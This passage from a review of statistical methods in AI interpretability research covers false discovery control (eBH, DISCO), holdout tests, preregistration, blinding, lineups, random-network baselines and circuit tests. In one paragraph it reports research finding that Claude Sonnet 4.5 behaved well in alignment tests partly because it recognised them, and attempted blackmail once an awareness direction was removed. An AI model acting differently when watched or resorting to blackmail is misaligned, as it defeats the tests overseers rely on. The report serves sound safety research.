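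With a target of 10%, this brought the average FDR on text tasks down to 2% or less for every method. On image tasks, it was 7% to 10% for four methods and 19% for the method of asking the model about itself. Madras and colleagues suspect that the agents sometimes proposed patterns too vague to test properly, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

The testing phase also reduced the number of true discoveries by an average of 36%. Part of this loss came from eBH rejecting real patterns that had weak evidence, and part came from the agents having only half as many queries for their search.

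### The DISCO procedure

The limits in eBH depend on K, which the researcher has to set beforehand. If the researcher in the example had allowed for 20 patterns but tested only five, the limits would have been four times as high, starting at 200, 100 and 66.7, and eBH would have accepted none of the five patterns.

Simply replacing 20 with 5 afterwards would invalidate the proof. If an agent decides how many patterns to test after seeing the evidence, K is no longer independent of the e-values, and the average of E/K may be too high. Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, limits what the agent can see so that the calculation can use the actual number of patterns tested.

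1. The agent proposes a new pattern or returns to an earlier one.
2. It sends a batch of new queries to the model.
3. A statistical test turns the outputs into a p-value and then an e-value.
4. DISCO multiplies this by the pattern's e-value so far. It stops testing the pattern if the result reaches 50 or after three batches, and also drops it if the result falls below 0.99.
5. When the queries run out, eBH is applied to every pattern the agent tested, including those it dropped.

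Suppose the agent suspects that French soup recipes are longer. Three batches give p-values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.01. The e-value rises from 1 to 5, then 12.5, then 62.5, and DISCO stops testing the pattern. Another idea gets a p-value of 0.36 in its first batch. Its e-value is 0.83, so DISCO drops it but still counts it.

By the end, the agent has tested eight patterns. Their e-values are 62.5, 55, 30 and 12.5, with the other four below 1. At a target of 10%, the limits for the patterns, ranked from highest e-value to lowest, are 80, 40, 26.7 and so on. The third pattern is the last to meet its limit, so eBH accepts the first three. If the researcher had allowed for 20 patterns, eBH would have accepted none.

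In the main version, the agent that chooses the next pattern sees only the earlier hypotheses, how often it tested each one, and whether each e-value was low, intermediate or high. It never sees the outputs or the exact e-values. DISCO also adjusts the target to account for its stopping rules. The guarantee applies as long as no false pattern reaches an e-value of 50, a condition the team expects to hold about 97% of the time on average.

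| Method | FDR, text | FDR, images | True discoveries per run, text | True discoveries per run, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive investigator, then eBH | 2% | 10% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Separate test for each pattern | 1% | 1% | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| DISCO | under 1% | 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 |

DISCO found more true patterns than the investigator with eBH, though the investigator's score would have been limited if it had a set number of patterns to report. The separate tests did about as well as DISCO, even though they accepted any pattern with an e-value above 10 and did not correct for how many patterns the agent tried. As with the students' claims about shoppers and sleepers, testing at all seems to have mattered more than correcting for the number of patterns tried.

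Correction matters more when real patterns are rare. Madras and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they placed a few patterns in a large artificial space, so they knew the right answers. The separate tests exceeded the target FDR, while DISCO stayed within it at targets from 1% to 20%. All the methods found only a small share of the patterns. Searching a million features for a few that represent deception may be more like this simulation than the recipe task.

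### Human and automated explorers

AI agents can make far more comparisons than people can. The students exploring synthetic data made about 28 each. Sheshadri and colleagues ran more than 11,000 investigations, 896 with each of 13 sets of tools, and each investigation could include many questions. If agents report whatever seems interesting, they could produce a large number of false discoveries even at a modest error rate.

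But software can record everything an agent requests, so nobody has to reconstruct afterwards what it looked at but didn't report, as researchers had to with the students. Researchers can tell from the logs alone that two-thirds of the runs with access to plain text completion never used it, or that reading Petri's summaries reduced the number of questions. DISCO relies on such a record because it has to count the patterns the agent tested and dropped.

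A log of requests can still omit comparisons. An agent that receives a list of 50 active features may consider dozens of possible themes and write down only one, as people do when reading a single bar chart. DISCO avoids this problem by making the agent state a hypothesis before collecting the data to test it.

Experimenters can also erase an agent's memory, give it different data and see what it does, which may prove a more important advantage than the logs. Gelman and Loken's difficulty was that nobody can know what a human researcher would have done with different data. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend running a whole analysis, including the choice of what to report, on a case where the target is absent. Fresh copies of an agent can repeat such a test hundreds of times, whereas people who know its purpose may behave differently the second time.

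## Stating a claim in advance and testing it on fresh data

A person who has labelled a feature by browsing can test the label on data that played no part in forming it. This method, called holdout confirmation, caught most of the false claims that students made in Zgraggen and colleagues' experiment. DISCO separates the search from the test in the same way for AI agents.

### Testing one label

Suppose a researcher has browsed GPT-2 Small and thinks a feature responds to text about steering vehicles. A holdout test could have five steps.

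1. **Freeze the label.** The researcher writes down its exact wording, how strong an activation must be to count as active, and the pass mark.
2. **Draw new text from a different source.** If the dashboard used web pages, the test might use novels. A program picks 50 passages that activate the feature at a range of strengths and 50 that don't, then shuffles them.
3. **Hide the activations.** Nobody involved in the predictions can see them.
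4. **Predict.** Someone who has seen only the label marks each passage as active or silent. The researcher shouldn't do this, because they may remember details of the original examples that the label leaves out.
5. **Score.** The program counts how many predictions were right.

Someone who tosses a coin for each passage will get 50 right on average. The chance of getting at least 58 right is 6.7%, and the chance of getting at least 59 is 4.4%. So 59 is the lowest pass mark that keeps the risk of accepting a worthless label below 5%.

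If the researcher tests 20 labels, the Bonferroni correction limits each label's risk of passing by chance to 0.25%. Guessing by coin toss gets at least 64 right 0.33% of the time and at least 65 right 0.18% of the time, so the pass mark rises to 65. Because the test uses new text, the correction has to cover only the 20 labels, not the hundreds of features the researcher may have opened while browsing.

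The higher mark will reject some labels that are partly right. A label that leads to correct predictions for 70% of passages in the long run will reach 65 about 88% of the time. One that does so for 60% will reach it only 18% of the time, though a label that weak may not be worth reporting.

Gelman's doubts about separating exploration from confirmation apply here too. Hullman and Gelman also cite a complaint by Devezer and colleagues that reformers have never defined the two terms unambiguously. A holdout test doesn't need these definitions, because it requires only that the test passages had no influence on the label, which other people can check from dated records. The objection is stronger when the influence is indirect, as when a researcher writes the test prompts by hand after learning which wordings activate the feature.

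A failed test also counts more against some claims than others. It counts directly against "this feature responds to steering", but only slightly against "GPT-2 Small has a steering feature somewhere", because the researcher can always look at another feature. Hullman and Gelman describe a similar distinction by Oberauer and Lewandowsky, who say that in discovery-oriented research, people use a theory to decide where to search, and finding nothing doesn't refute the theory.

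### What a passing score can hide

A label can pass the test and still be much too narrow or too broad. Both labels in this table lead to 66 correct predictions out of 100.

| | Narrow label | Broad label |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits, feature active | 18 | 50 |
| Label fits, feature silent | 2 | 34 |
| Label doesn't fit, feature active | 32 | 0 |
| Label doesn't fit, feature silent | 48 | 16 |
| Precision (share of active passages that fit the label) | 36% | 100% |
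| Recall (share of fitting passages that activate the feature) | 90% | 60% |

The researcher should therefore report precision and recall as well as the total score. The recall in the table is also too high, because the program chose equal numbers of active and silent passages. Suppose the feature is active in 1% of ordinary passages, or 100 out of 10,000. The narrow label would fit 36 of those 100. It would also fit 4% of the 9,900 silent passages, or 396. The feature would then be active on 36 of the 432 passages that fit the label, which is a recall of 8% instead of 90%. To measure recall properly, the researcher needs a second sample, made up of passages from ordinary text that fit the label.

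The way a program selects and presents the passages can also give away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined a test that Neuronpedia has used to evaluate labels. An AI model receives a label and some short examples with certain tokens marked, then classifies each example by whether the marked tokens match the label. The program that prepared the examples put an average of 3.6 marks on inactive examples and 1.9 on active ones. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and counts the marks. Given the number of marks on the inactive examples, the rule was 96.9% accurate, averaged over active and inactive examples. The AI models that read the labels were 83.8% accurate.

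A high score on such a test is weak evidence that the label is accurate, because a method that never reads the label can score even higher. Chen found no sign that the AI models were counting marks, and didn't show that the flaw changes which features score better than others. Chen recommends cutting the passages at random points, so that the strongest activation isn't always in the middle, and repeating the test with labels from other features. On passages cut this way, one AI model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when it used the right labels and 0.01 when it used the wrong ones.

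A label can have high precision and recall even if the network doesn't use the feature. In *Readable Is Not Steerable*, Modgil (2026) studied networks trained on simulated fluid flow and found a direction in one of them that almost perfectly tracked the flow's spectral shape (roughly, how its energy divides between large and small swirls). Pushing the activations along that direction didn't change the output. A researcher who claims that GPT-2 Small relies on its steering feature should therefore also predict the effect of an intervention. For example, they could predict that removing the feature will make the model worse at continuing sentences about steering but not other sentences, and state in advance how large the difference must be.

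### What to hold out

The more general the claim, the more the researcher has to hold out. New passages from the same website are enough to test a claim about that website. A claim about English text in general needs new sources, because the BERT neuron that Bolukbasi and colleagues described seemed to have a different meaning in each text collection. When the test uses handwritten prompts, the names, objects and sentence patterns should also be new, since Sutter and colleagues' flexible alignment maps failed only when the names were new.

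To test a claim that a feature is part of the model, not an accident of one SAE, researchers need SAEs trained from other random seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how many features reappeared across seeds at three settings of k, which controls how many features can be active at once. After a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with k at 64 and 56% with k at 128, but almost none with k at 256. A researcher who browsed only one SAE with k at 256 would therefore probably have labelled features that no other run would reproduce. Six statistics from a single run predicted fairly well which features were stable. These statistics could help researchers who can't train more SAEs, but they don't replace a check on another seed.

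Researchers can set aside seeds of the main model too. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules a model keeps during training, reserved three seeds before training any models from them. It then trained those models in the same way as the others but has never evaluated or plotted them, so they can be used for a later replication.

For claims about language models in general, the holdout has to include other models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes testing on a model that hasn't been released yet, so that nobody can have tuned the prompts to suit it. Before the release, the researcher records the prompts, the measure, the eligible model families, and what to do if the new model gives too many unusable answers.

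That proposal concerns outputs. Applying it to internals is harder because feature 15813 in one model does not correspond to feature 15813 in another. The plan would therefore need a rule for finding the feature. For example, the researcher could choose the feature that best tracks steering in one set of passages and test it on a second set.

### Why a holdout wears out

A holdout protects against chance patterns only while its results don't influence the claims being tested. Suppose a researcher makes 50 guesses about when a feature is active, each no better than a coin flip, and scores them all on the same 100 held-out passages. About 23 of them will score above 50 by luck. The researcher keeps those and, for each passage, predicts whatever most of them predict. This combined guess will be right on about 66 of the 100 passages on average, but on only about half of any new passages.

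The researcher has now run 51 tests, for which the Bonferroni pass mark is also 66. So the worthless guess has a good chance of passing even though the researcher counted every test. The correction fails because the researcher used the earlier scores to build the final guess. Someone who rewords a label after each disappointing result and tests it again on the same passages does something similar, though usually less efficiently.

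The simplest remedy is to use each holdout once. In later studies, Modgil enforced this with software that opened the test data only if the researcher had already committed the plan and was running the final evaluation script. Modgil then retired the data.

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout for when new data are hard to get. A program keeps the holdout hidden and scores each claim on both the exploration data and the holdout. If the two scores are close, the program returns the exploration score, which the researcher could already calculate. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The researcher therefore learns whether a claim holds up but very little about the quirks of the holdout. After a fixed number of large differences, the researcher needs a new holdout.

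The noise must be large enough to hide the influence of any single case, so a reusable holdout has to be large, and 100 passages would be too few. For ordinary text, drawing another sample is easier. A reusable holdout makes more sense for data that would be expensive to replace, such as a large collection of conversations that experts have checked for deception.

### What preregistration adds

Even with fresh data, a researcher can choose a convenient measure after seeing the results. If the steering label scores only 55, the researcher might notice that it did well on long passages and report those. Preregistration is meant to prevent this by recording the claim, the test and the criterion for success before anyone sees the test data. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) traces the practice to clinical trials and describes it as publishing a time-stamped plan,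 following it as closely as possible, and reporting any departures from it.

How much "pre-registered" guarantees depends on where the plan was filed and what the researchers had already seen. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) uses the term for files in the project's own repository, and states that no outside registry holds them. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) used a public registry, but disclosed that its authors had already seen one model's accuracy on two benchmarks when they registered.

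A public plan also doesn't force anyone to publish a disappointing result. According to *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), the usual remedy is a registered report, in which reviewers assess the plan before any results exist. A workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS tried this format in 2020. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer argued for its use in language technology research in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021).

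The best-known evidence that preregistration matters comes from medicine. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin compared large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. The drop fits the idea that researchers used to pick whichever outcome looked best, but other changes in medicine between the two periods could explain part of it. The comparison also doesn't measure how many of the earlier findings were false.

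### Two objections to preregistration

Hullman and Gelman summarise an argument by Szollosi and colleagues (2020) that preregistration doesn't strengthen a weak test. A test is informative only if the statistical prediction follows closely from the theory, and a researcher can preregister a prediction that hardly follows from it. Szollosi and colleagues also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will make people think harder about their theories.

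A preregistered prediction can come true without showing that a feature's label is right. For example, a researcher could preregister that a "steering" feature will be more active on a car manual than on a poem, but we would expect the same result if the feature responded to machines or instructions. The plan has to include passages that would separate the label from its likely rivals. Preregistration can't supply those passages, but it lets readers see whether the researcher included them.

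Rubin (2025), in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy*, makes a more philosophical objection. Supporters say that preregistration helps readers judge how severe a test was. Rubin replies that this is true only for some meanings of "severe". For the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. This depends on everything the researcher tried, including tests they didn't report, so a public plan is useful. Karl Popper instead compared how probable the evidence is with and without the claim:

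severity = p(evidence, given the claim and background knowledge) / p(evidence, given background knowledge alone)

For example, the steering feature in GPT-2 Small is active on 0.011% of tokens. If the label implies a 90% chance that the feature will be active on a particular token, and it is, the severity is 0.9/0.00011, or about 8,000. If the researcher makes the same prediction about a passage from a sample in which half the passages activate the feature, the severity is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Neither number depends on when the researcher thought of the label or how many other labels they tried, so preregistration doesn't affect them.

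Rubin applies similar reasoning to error rates. Suppose a researcher tests 20 worthless labels at the 5% level and reports only the one that passes. In Rubin's view, the error rate for the claim about that label is still 5%, because the other 19 tests were about other labels.

That is a coherent way to describe a single test, but a reader of the published list needs to know what share of its labels are false. On average, one of the 20 worthless labels will pass, and every label the researcher reports will be false. The false discovery rate describes the whole list, and estimating it requires knowing about the labels that failed. Popper's approach still helps in designing the test. He wanted tests in which a claim and a serious rival predict different results. For the steering feature, that might mean using sentences about steering committees.

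Rubin also argues that if researchers are allowed to depart from their plan when the data seem to require it, the true error rate becomes unknown. This is a serious problem when new data are hard to get, but someone studying a model can usually treat the first holdout as exploration, write a revised plan and draw another sample.

### Preregistered studies of models

*HiPACE* (2026), a study of feature absorption, in which a specific SAE feature takes the place of a general one, shows how such a revision can work. It preregistered a measure, but the correlation was 0.41 in the opposite direction to the prediction. The study traced this to differences in the size of the groups of related concepts. It then developed a new measure on one set of groups and froze the procedure before scoring another, so that the new measure was tested on data that hadn't shaped it. The paper still reports the original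 prediction as a failure.

Other preregistered studies also report many failures. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), which studies merging several trained models into one, preregistered fourteen predictions. Seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which compares how different models represent the same things, lists every failed prediction. When a clear trend misses its preregistered threshold, the paper reports both the failure and the size of the trend.

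In Modgil's first study, a network that had learned to predict fluid flow did not meet the criteria for organising its activations around physical quantities better than an untrained network. The other two studies partly supported their claims. In one, Modgil looked for a direction that would change the flow's spectral shape without changing much else. Three of five new training runs had such a direction, but the plan required four. Without that requirement, Modgil could easily have reported three out of five as a success.

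These studies show that researchers who know their models well often predict the results wrongly. The studies don't measure how much preregistration reduces false discoveries, because nobody ran the same projects without it. People who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

Preregistration doesn't suit some useful work. In interviews for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), one participant was enthusiastic about it but worried that it could not have applied to an earlier analysis that gave them important insights into transformers, the type of network behind most language models. This is a good reason not to require a plan for exploration, which Méloux and colleagues also exempt from their rules, but any specific claim that exploration produces still needs to be tested. Modgil separates exploration from testing by tagging every result as confirmatory, exploratory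 or post hoc, so readers can tell that the direction that tracked spectral shape but changed nothing came from exploration.

### Drawing an expectation before seeing the data

A lighter version of preregistration is to ask people what they expect just before they see a chart. *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery* (Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 online participants. Each answered 16 questions about how two variables are related, such as whether films with more celebrity actors get better ratings. Half first drew a line showing the relationship they expected and indicated how sure they were. Everyone then saw a scatterplot and described what they thought the true relationship was.

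In the data the team generated, eight questions involved a real relationship and eight did not. Fourteen of the 16 scatterplots had only nine points, and six of those were misleading.

| | Drew an expectation first | Saw the data first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 54% | 44.5% |
| False discovery rate | 47.2% | 53.5% |

The difference in correct answers was statistically significant. The false discovery rate fell by about 6 percentage points, or 12% of its original value, but the team did not report a significance test for this drop. Nearly half of the relationships people reported were still false. Both groups took about the same time.

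Koonchanok and colleagues expected the drawing to help most with misleading scatterplots, by making people more sceptical of them. They found no evidence of this, since it helped about equally with all kinds. Drawing a line may instead have helped by reminding participants of what they already knew. The team had set the true relationships to match the average beliefs of 40 other online workers, so someone who ignored the data and always gave the popular answer would have got all 16 questions right.

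This makes the result hard to apply to features. Most people have a reasonable idea of how phone use relates to sleep, but nobody has similar everyday knowledge of what a random direction in GPT-2 Small responds to. A researcher's expectation might come from the label at the top of the dashboard, and writing that expectation down could make the researcher more attached to it. There was some hint of this in the experiment. People who had drawn an expectation were less willing to trust the larger, 40-point scatterplots, and one decided that a sample contradicting their belief was "wrong in some sense".

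In a second experiment, all 120 participants drew their expectations first. For some, the team highlighted points that contradicted the drawing, and for others it showed how uncertain the pattern was. Neither addition made a reliable difference, and false discovery rates stayed between 44.6% and 46.7%. Koonchanok and colleagues suggest repeating the study with true relationships that go against popular belief, which would be closer to what someone interpreting a network faces.

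### Blinding

Blinding means hiding information that could bias someone's judgment. When Koonchanok and colleagues marked the answers, the people deciding what each answer meant didn't know which group had written it. Hiding the activations from the person predicting them serves the same purpose.

In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) used blinding to compare a new kind of SAE with an ordinary one. The new kind saves storage by fixing most of the numbers in each feature's direction at zero. Mendoza-Smith made dashboards for 75 features, 25 from each of three SAEs, and replaced their names with anonymous codes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o read the 15 strongest examples for each feature, rated from 1 to 5 how well the examples fitted together, then proposed a label or answered "no clear concept".

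| SAE | Average coherence | Features given a label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.59 | 100% |
| New, up to 200 of 512 numbers not zero | 3.72 | 96% |
| New, up to 7 of 512 numbers not zero | 2.83 | 84% |

The judges couldn't tell which SAE a feature came from, so they couldn't favour the new design. The difference between the first two rows is well within the margin of error, but the drop in the last row is real.

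However, the labels could still be wrong despite the blinding, because the judges saw only the strongest examples and nobody tested the labels on new text. The judges also labeled 84% of the features in the least coherent group, even though they were allowed to say that there was no clear concept. Some of those labels may be good, but critics of browsing worry about this same willingness to find a theme.

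A researcher could also use blinding to check for this habit. The person predicting the activations would get the correct label for some sets of passages and another feature's label for the rest, without knowing which was which. If the predictions were equally good with both kinds of label, the predictor would be relying on something other than the label.

### Validation on a practical task

Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends a different check in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It advises researchers to explore freely for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then show that what they found can do something measurable. The team calls this a proxy task because it stands in for a larger goal, such as making future models safe. If researchers can't find a proxy task after a real effort, the team advises them to move on.

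One of its examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in alignment tests, partly because it could often tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Google DeepMind considers such a result better evidence than a claim that a feature affects the model and that its dashboard suggests evaluation awareness. Other people can measure a change in behaviour without agreeing on how to label the direction, whereas a dashboard can be interpreted in many ways.

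But a practical effect doesn't confirm the explanation for it. Subtracting a direction could increase bad behaviour by damaging the model in some other way, and the DeepMind team says that ruling out such side effects is a central difficulty. The team also warns that researchers can fit a method too closely to the task. A lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could score well on a test but miss real deception.

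The team also lets researchers choose the task after they have explored, to suit what they found. This is reasonable, since nobody can pick the right task for a discovery they haven't made yet. But it creates forking paths, because a researcher with a worthless direction and twenty possible tasks may well find one on which it seems to help. In the Claude example, several directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't increase blackmail, so the researchers had to keep looking. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al.) similarly warns that a practical benchmark can still produce false discoveries if it has no comparison case and no estimate of uncertainty.

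Researchers can address this and still choose a task late. Once they have picked the direction and the task, they can write down how large an effect they expect and measure it on prompts they haven't used before. In the Claude example, they would fix one direction, predict how much more often the model will attempt blackmail, and test the prediction on scenarios they didn't use to choose the direction.

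## Comparing with random baselines and counting every look

To judge a score, or a page that looks striking, a researcher needs to know what the same analysis would produce if there were nothing to find. For example, a label that correctly predicts 70 of 100 held-out passages is less impressive if labels for a random network do equally well. One way to make this comparison requires only a set of charts and someone to look at them.

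### Hiding the real plot among decoys

*Statistical inference for exploratory data analysis and model diagnostics* (Buja, Cook and colleagues, 2009) proposed treating a plot as a test statistic and the person looking at it as the statistical test. *Graphical Inference for Infovis* (Wickham, Cook and colleagues, 2010) introduced the idea to data visualisation.

In their lineup protocol, a computer makes 19 decoy plots from data in which the pattern is absent, for example by shuffling one column of a table so that it is unrelated to the others. It then puts the real plot at a random position among the decoys, and someone who has never seen the data picks the plot that looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern either, all 20 plots come from the same process, so even a viewer who sees patterns everywhere has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The lineup therefore has a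 known 5% error rate, and nobody has to measure how easily the viewer is fooled.

If a viewer picks the wrong plot, the data may still contain a pattern that is hard to see. Wickham and colleagues suggest using several viewers to get stronger evidence. If two of five viewers pick the plot of the real data, their formula gives a p-value of 2.3%.

That formula assumes that viewers pick independently, which is doubtful. Random data sometimes look odd by luck, and most viewers may then pick the same plot. If all viewers agreed about which plot looks oddest, five correct picks from one lineup would be no stronger evidence than one, so the p-value would still be 5%. Showing each viewer new decoys would help, but real data without a pattern would still look odder than all 95 decoys 1 time in 96, compared with the 1 in 3.2 million that the formula gives.

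The team's other protocol, the Rorschach, trains people by having them describe what they see in plots of purely random data. One example presents nine histograms as the accuracy of 500 participants on nine tasks. All nine show random draws from a flat distribution, but it is easy to see patterns in them, such as a peak at around 70% accuracy on one task. Interpretability researchers could train the same way by reading pages from a random network before they browse a trained one.

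How often people spot real patterns in a lineup depends on the data and the type of chart. *Visualization According to Statisticians* (2023) mentions later work that used lineups to test for clusters on maps and to examine how well common charts show gaps and outliers. Those results don't show how well people would do with 20 pages of text snippets, and no one appears to have published a test of that.

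A lineup can also account for a search that happened before anyone saw the plot. Slides from a CUSO statistics course (2015) show 48 wasps of four types, plotted so that the types are as far apart as possible. The computer that made the plot had 40 genetic measurements to combine, so it could probably have separated the wasps even if their labels were random. To make each decoy fair, the computer has to shuffle the labels and search again for the view that best separates them.

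### A lineup of feature dashboards

A researcher could test the steering feature in GPT-2 Small in a similar way. They would train an SAE on a copy of the model with random weights, choose 19 of its features at random, and mix their pages with the steering feature's page. A colleague would then try to identify the page from the trained model without seeing any labels.

The pages must not differ in ways that give away the answer. All the features should be active on a similar share of tokens, and the snippets should come from the same text and have the same length and format. The researcher can't act as the viewer, because they have already seen the real page. Wickham and colleagues make the same point about anyone who has already seen the data.

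The steering feature could easily fail this test. Random networks have tidy features for single words, so 20 snippets containing "steering" might not stand out. A feature that responds to "helm", "rudder" and "wheel" would be more likely to pass, since Heap and colleagues found that random networks had few or no features covering many different words. A correct pick would show that the page differs from the random ones, but it wouldn't confirm the label. The colleague should also explain what made the page stand out.

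The lineup is also unfair if the researcher picked the most striking of 80 features and the decoys are ordinary random ones. Even if the 80 features and 19 decoys all came from the same random process, the most striking of the 99 would have an 80/99, or 81%, chance of being among the researcher's 80. To bring the error rate back to 5%, each decoy must also be the most striking of 80 features. That means searching 19 × 80 = 1,520 random features, which is too many for most people to read but feasible if a program ranks both the trained and the random features.

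### Replacing the viewer with a score

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a Monte Carlo test that does this comparison with numbers. The researcher chooses a score, such as how accurately a label predicts activations, and runs the whole analysis on the trained network and on B random networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

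The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network as one of the B + 1 candidates, just as the real plot is one of the 20 in a lineup. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/(B + 1). With 19 random networks it is 0.05, and with 100 it is about 0.0099. If two of 19 random networks matched the trained one, the p-value would be 3/20, or 0.15.

Méloux and colleagues used 100 random networks to test probes on BERT. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random networks only in the middle layers.

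The other layers may still contain the information despite these results. As with the locations of places, much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token embeddings. The test measures how much training improves a probe's accuracy, and that improvement may be small even if the trained model uses the information much better.

Correcting for many looks requires more random networks. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers lowers the threshold to 0.0042, which no layer could reach with only 100 random networks. The researcher would need at least 239, or 1,599 to correct for 80 features. Running that many may be practical for a simple probe, but a claim about SAE features would require training a new SAE for each random network.

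### Choosing what to randomise

Méloux and colleagues list several baselines and recommend that researchers report which one they used. The baselines can lead to very different conclusions about the same finding.

| Baseline | Explanation it can rule out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The pattern comes from the text, the architecture or the method | A run for each network, and often a new SAE |
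| One block with new random weights | The pattern doesn't depend on what that block learned | Part of a run |
| Randomly rotated activations | Any other set of directions would look as meaningful | Almost none |
| Shuffled labels | The method matched activations to labels by chance | Refitting the probe |
| An early checkpoint | The pattern was already there at that stage of training | Someone must have saved the checkpoint |

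Shuffling the labels takes little compute, but it can't show that a network learned anything, because the sentiment probe on a BERT with random weights would probably pass the shuffled-label test too.

A rotation keeps all the distances and angles between activations but mixes the neurons together, so it is a good baseline for testing the claim that individual neurons have special meanings. It is useless as a baseline for a linear probe, which scores an activation x by multiplying it by a list of weights w. If R is the rotation, a new probe with weights Rw gives the rotated activations the same scores, since (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x. For an SAE trained on the original activations, the baseline is too easy to beat, because rotating the activations scrambles the SAE's features.

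Giving one block new weights helps locate where a pattern arises, but it also sends unfamiliar activations to every later block. If the pattern disappears several layers later, the cause could be general damage to the model. An early checkpoint may already have learned the pattern, so finding it there suggests that the pattern arose by that point in training, not that it arose without training.

Researchers can also compare a direction with random directions in the same network. Janik and Sankaran (2022), in *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization*, drew 500 random directions in a small classifier. They made a small push along each one and measured how much the effect on the classifier's predictions varied between inputs. They used the bulk of these results to estimate what an unimportant direction looks like, then flagged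 the outliers. This relies on most directions being unimportant. If most mattered, the method would flag only the extremes. Janik and Sankaran also built an interactive browser for exploring directions, and say that their approach can suggest concepts but not verify them.

### Comparing circuits with random circuits

A circuit is a small part of a network that supposedly carries out one task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested six circuits from earlier work. Researchers had found four in trained models, and the other two came from artificial models built to contain a known circuit. One of the four is meant to explain how GPT-2 Small names the recipient in sentences about Mary and John, and another how it completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

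In one test, the team compared how closely a circuit and 100 random circuits reproduced the full model's behaviour. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it had enough connections. A circuit passed if the team could be 95% confident that it did better than at least 90% of all random circuits, which required it to beat at least 96 of the 100 they built.

All four circuits from trained models were clearly better than random ones. The two in GPT-2 Small beat random circuits that contained 90% of the model's connections. But the team also set three much stricter tests:

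- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. The team added random paths to the circuit and used the effect of removing their connections as the baseline.

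| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two artificial circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Naming the recipient | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The team could remove about half the connections from the circuit for later years, and about 20% from the circuit for recipients, without making either less faithful to the model. So although both circuits are far better than random ones, they don't accurately describe how the model does the task. A paper that reported only the comparison with random circuits would make them look more accurate than they are.

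Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than it may seem. A circuit passes if researchers find no clear difference or relationship, and having less data makes that more likely. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a real problem.

The team also found a problem with a common test of circuits, which replaces a circuit's activations with those from an altered prompt and measures how much worse the output gets. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the activations of either of the two circuits made the output worse than replacing those of the entire model, so the size of this effect alone is a poor measure of a circuit's quality.

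### Fake features with matching correlations

Random networks are a poor guide to which of a trained model's features are related to a particular task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses Model-X knockoffs for this problem, a method that pairs each real feature with a fake one. It generates the fakes without using the task labels, but they should have the same correlations with one another and with the other real features as the originals do.

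For a single feature x with mean 0 and variance 1, a fake can be written as

fake = (1 − s)x + √(2s − s²) × random noise

The fake also has variance 1, and its correlation with the original is 1 − s, so a larger s makes the two easier to tell apart. With hundreds of features, the calculation uses all their correlations at once. If some features nearly duplicate others, s has to be small, so the fakes become close copies of the originals and the method loses power.

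Enkhbayar took an SAE with 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia-70M and kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier on the 512 real features and their 512 fakes to predict whether each sentence was positive. For each pair, W is the size of the real feature's weight minus the size of the fake's weight, so it is above zero if the classifier relied more on the real feature.

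If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier has no reason to prefer it to its fake, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of pairs in which the fake wins by a given margin is therefore an estimate of how many useless features win by that margin. The method selects every feature with W of at least t, where t is the smallest margin for which

(1 + number of pairs with W ≤ −t) / (number of pairs with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

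The margin was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 fakes won by that much. At a false discovery rate of 10%, about 13 of the 129 would be false.

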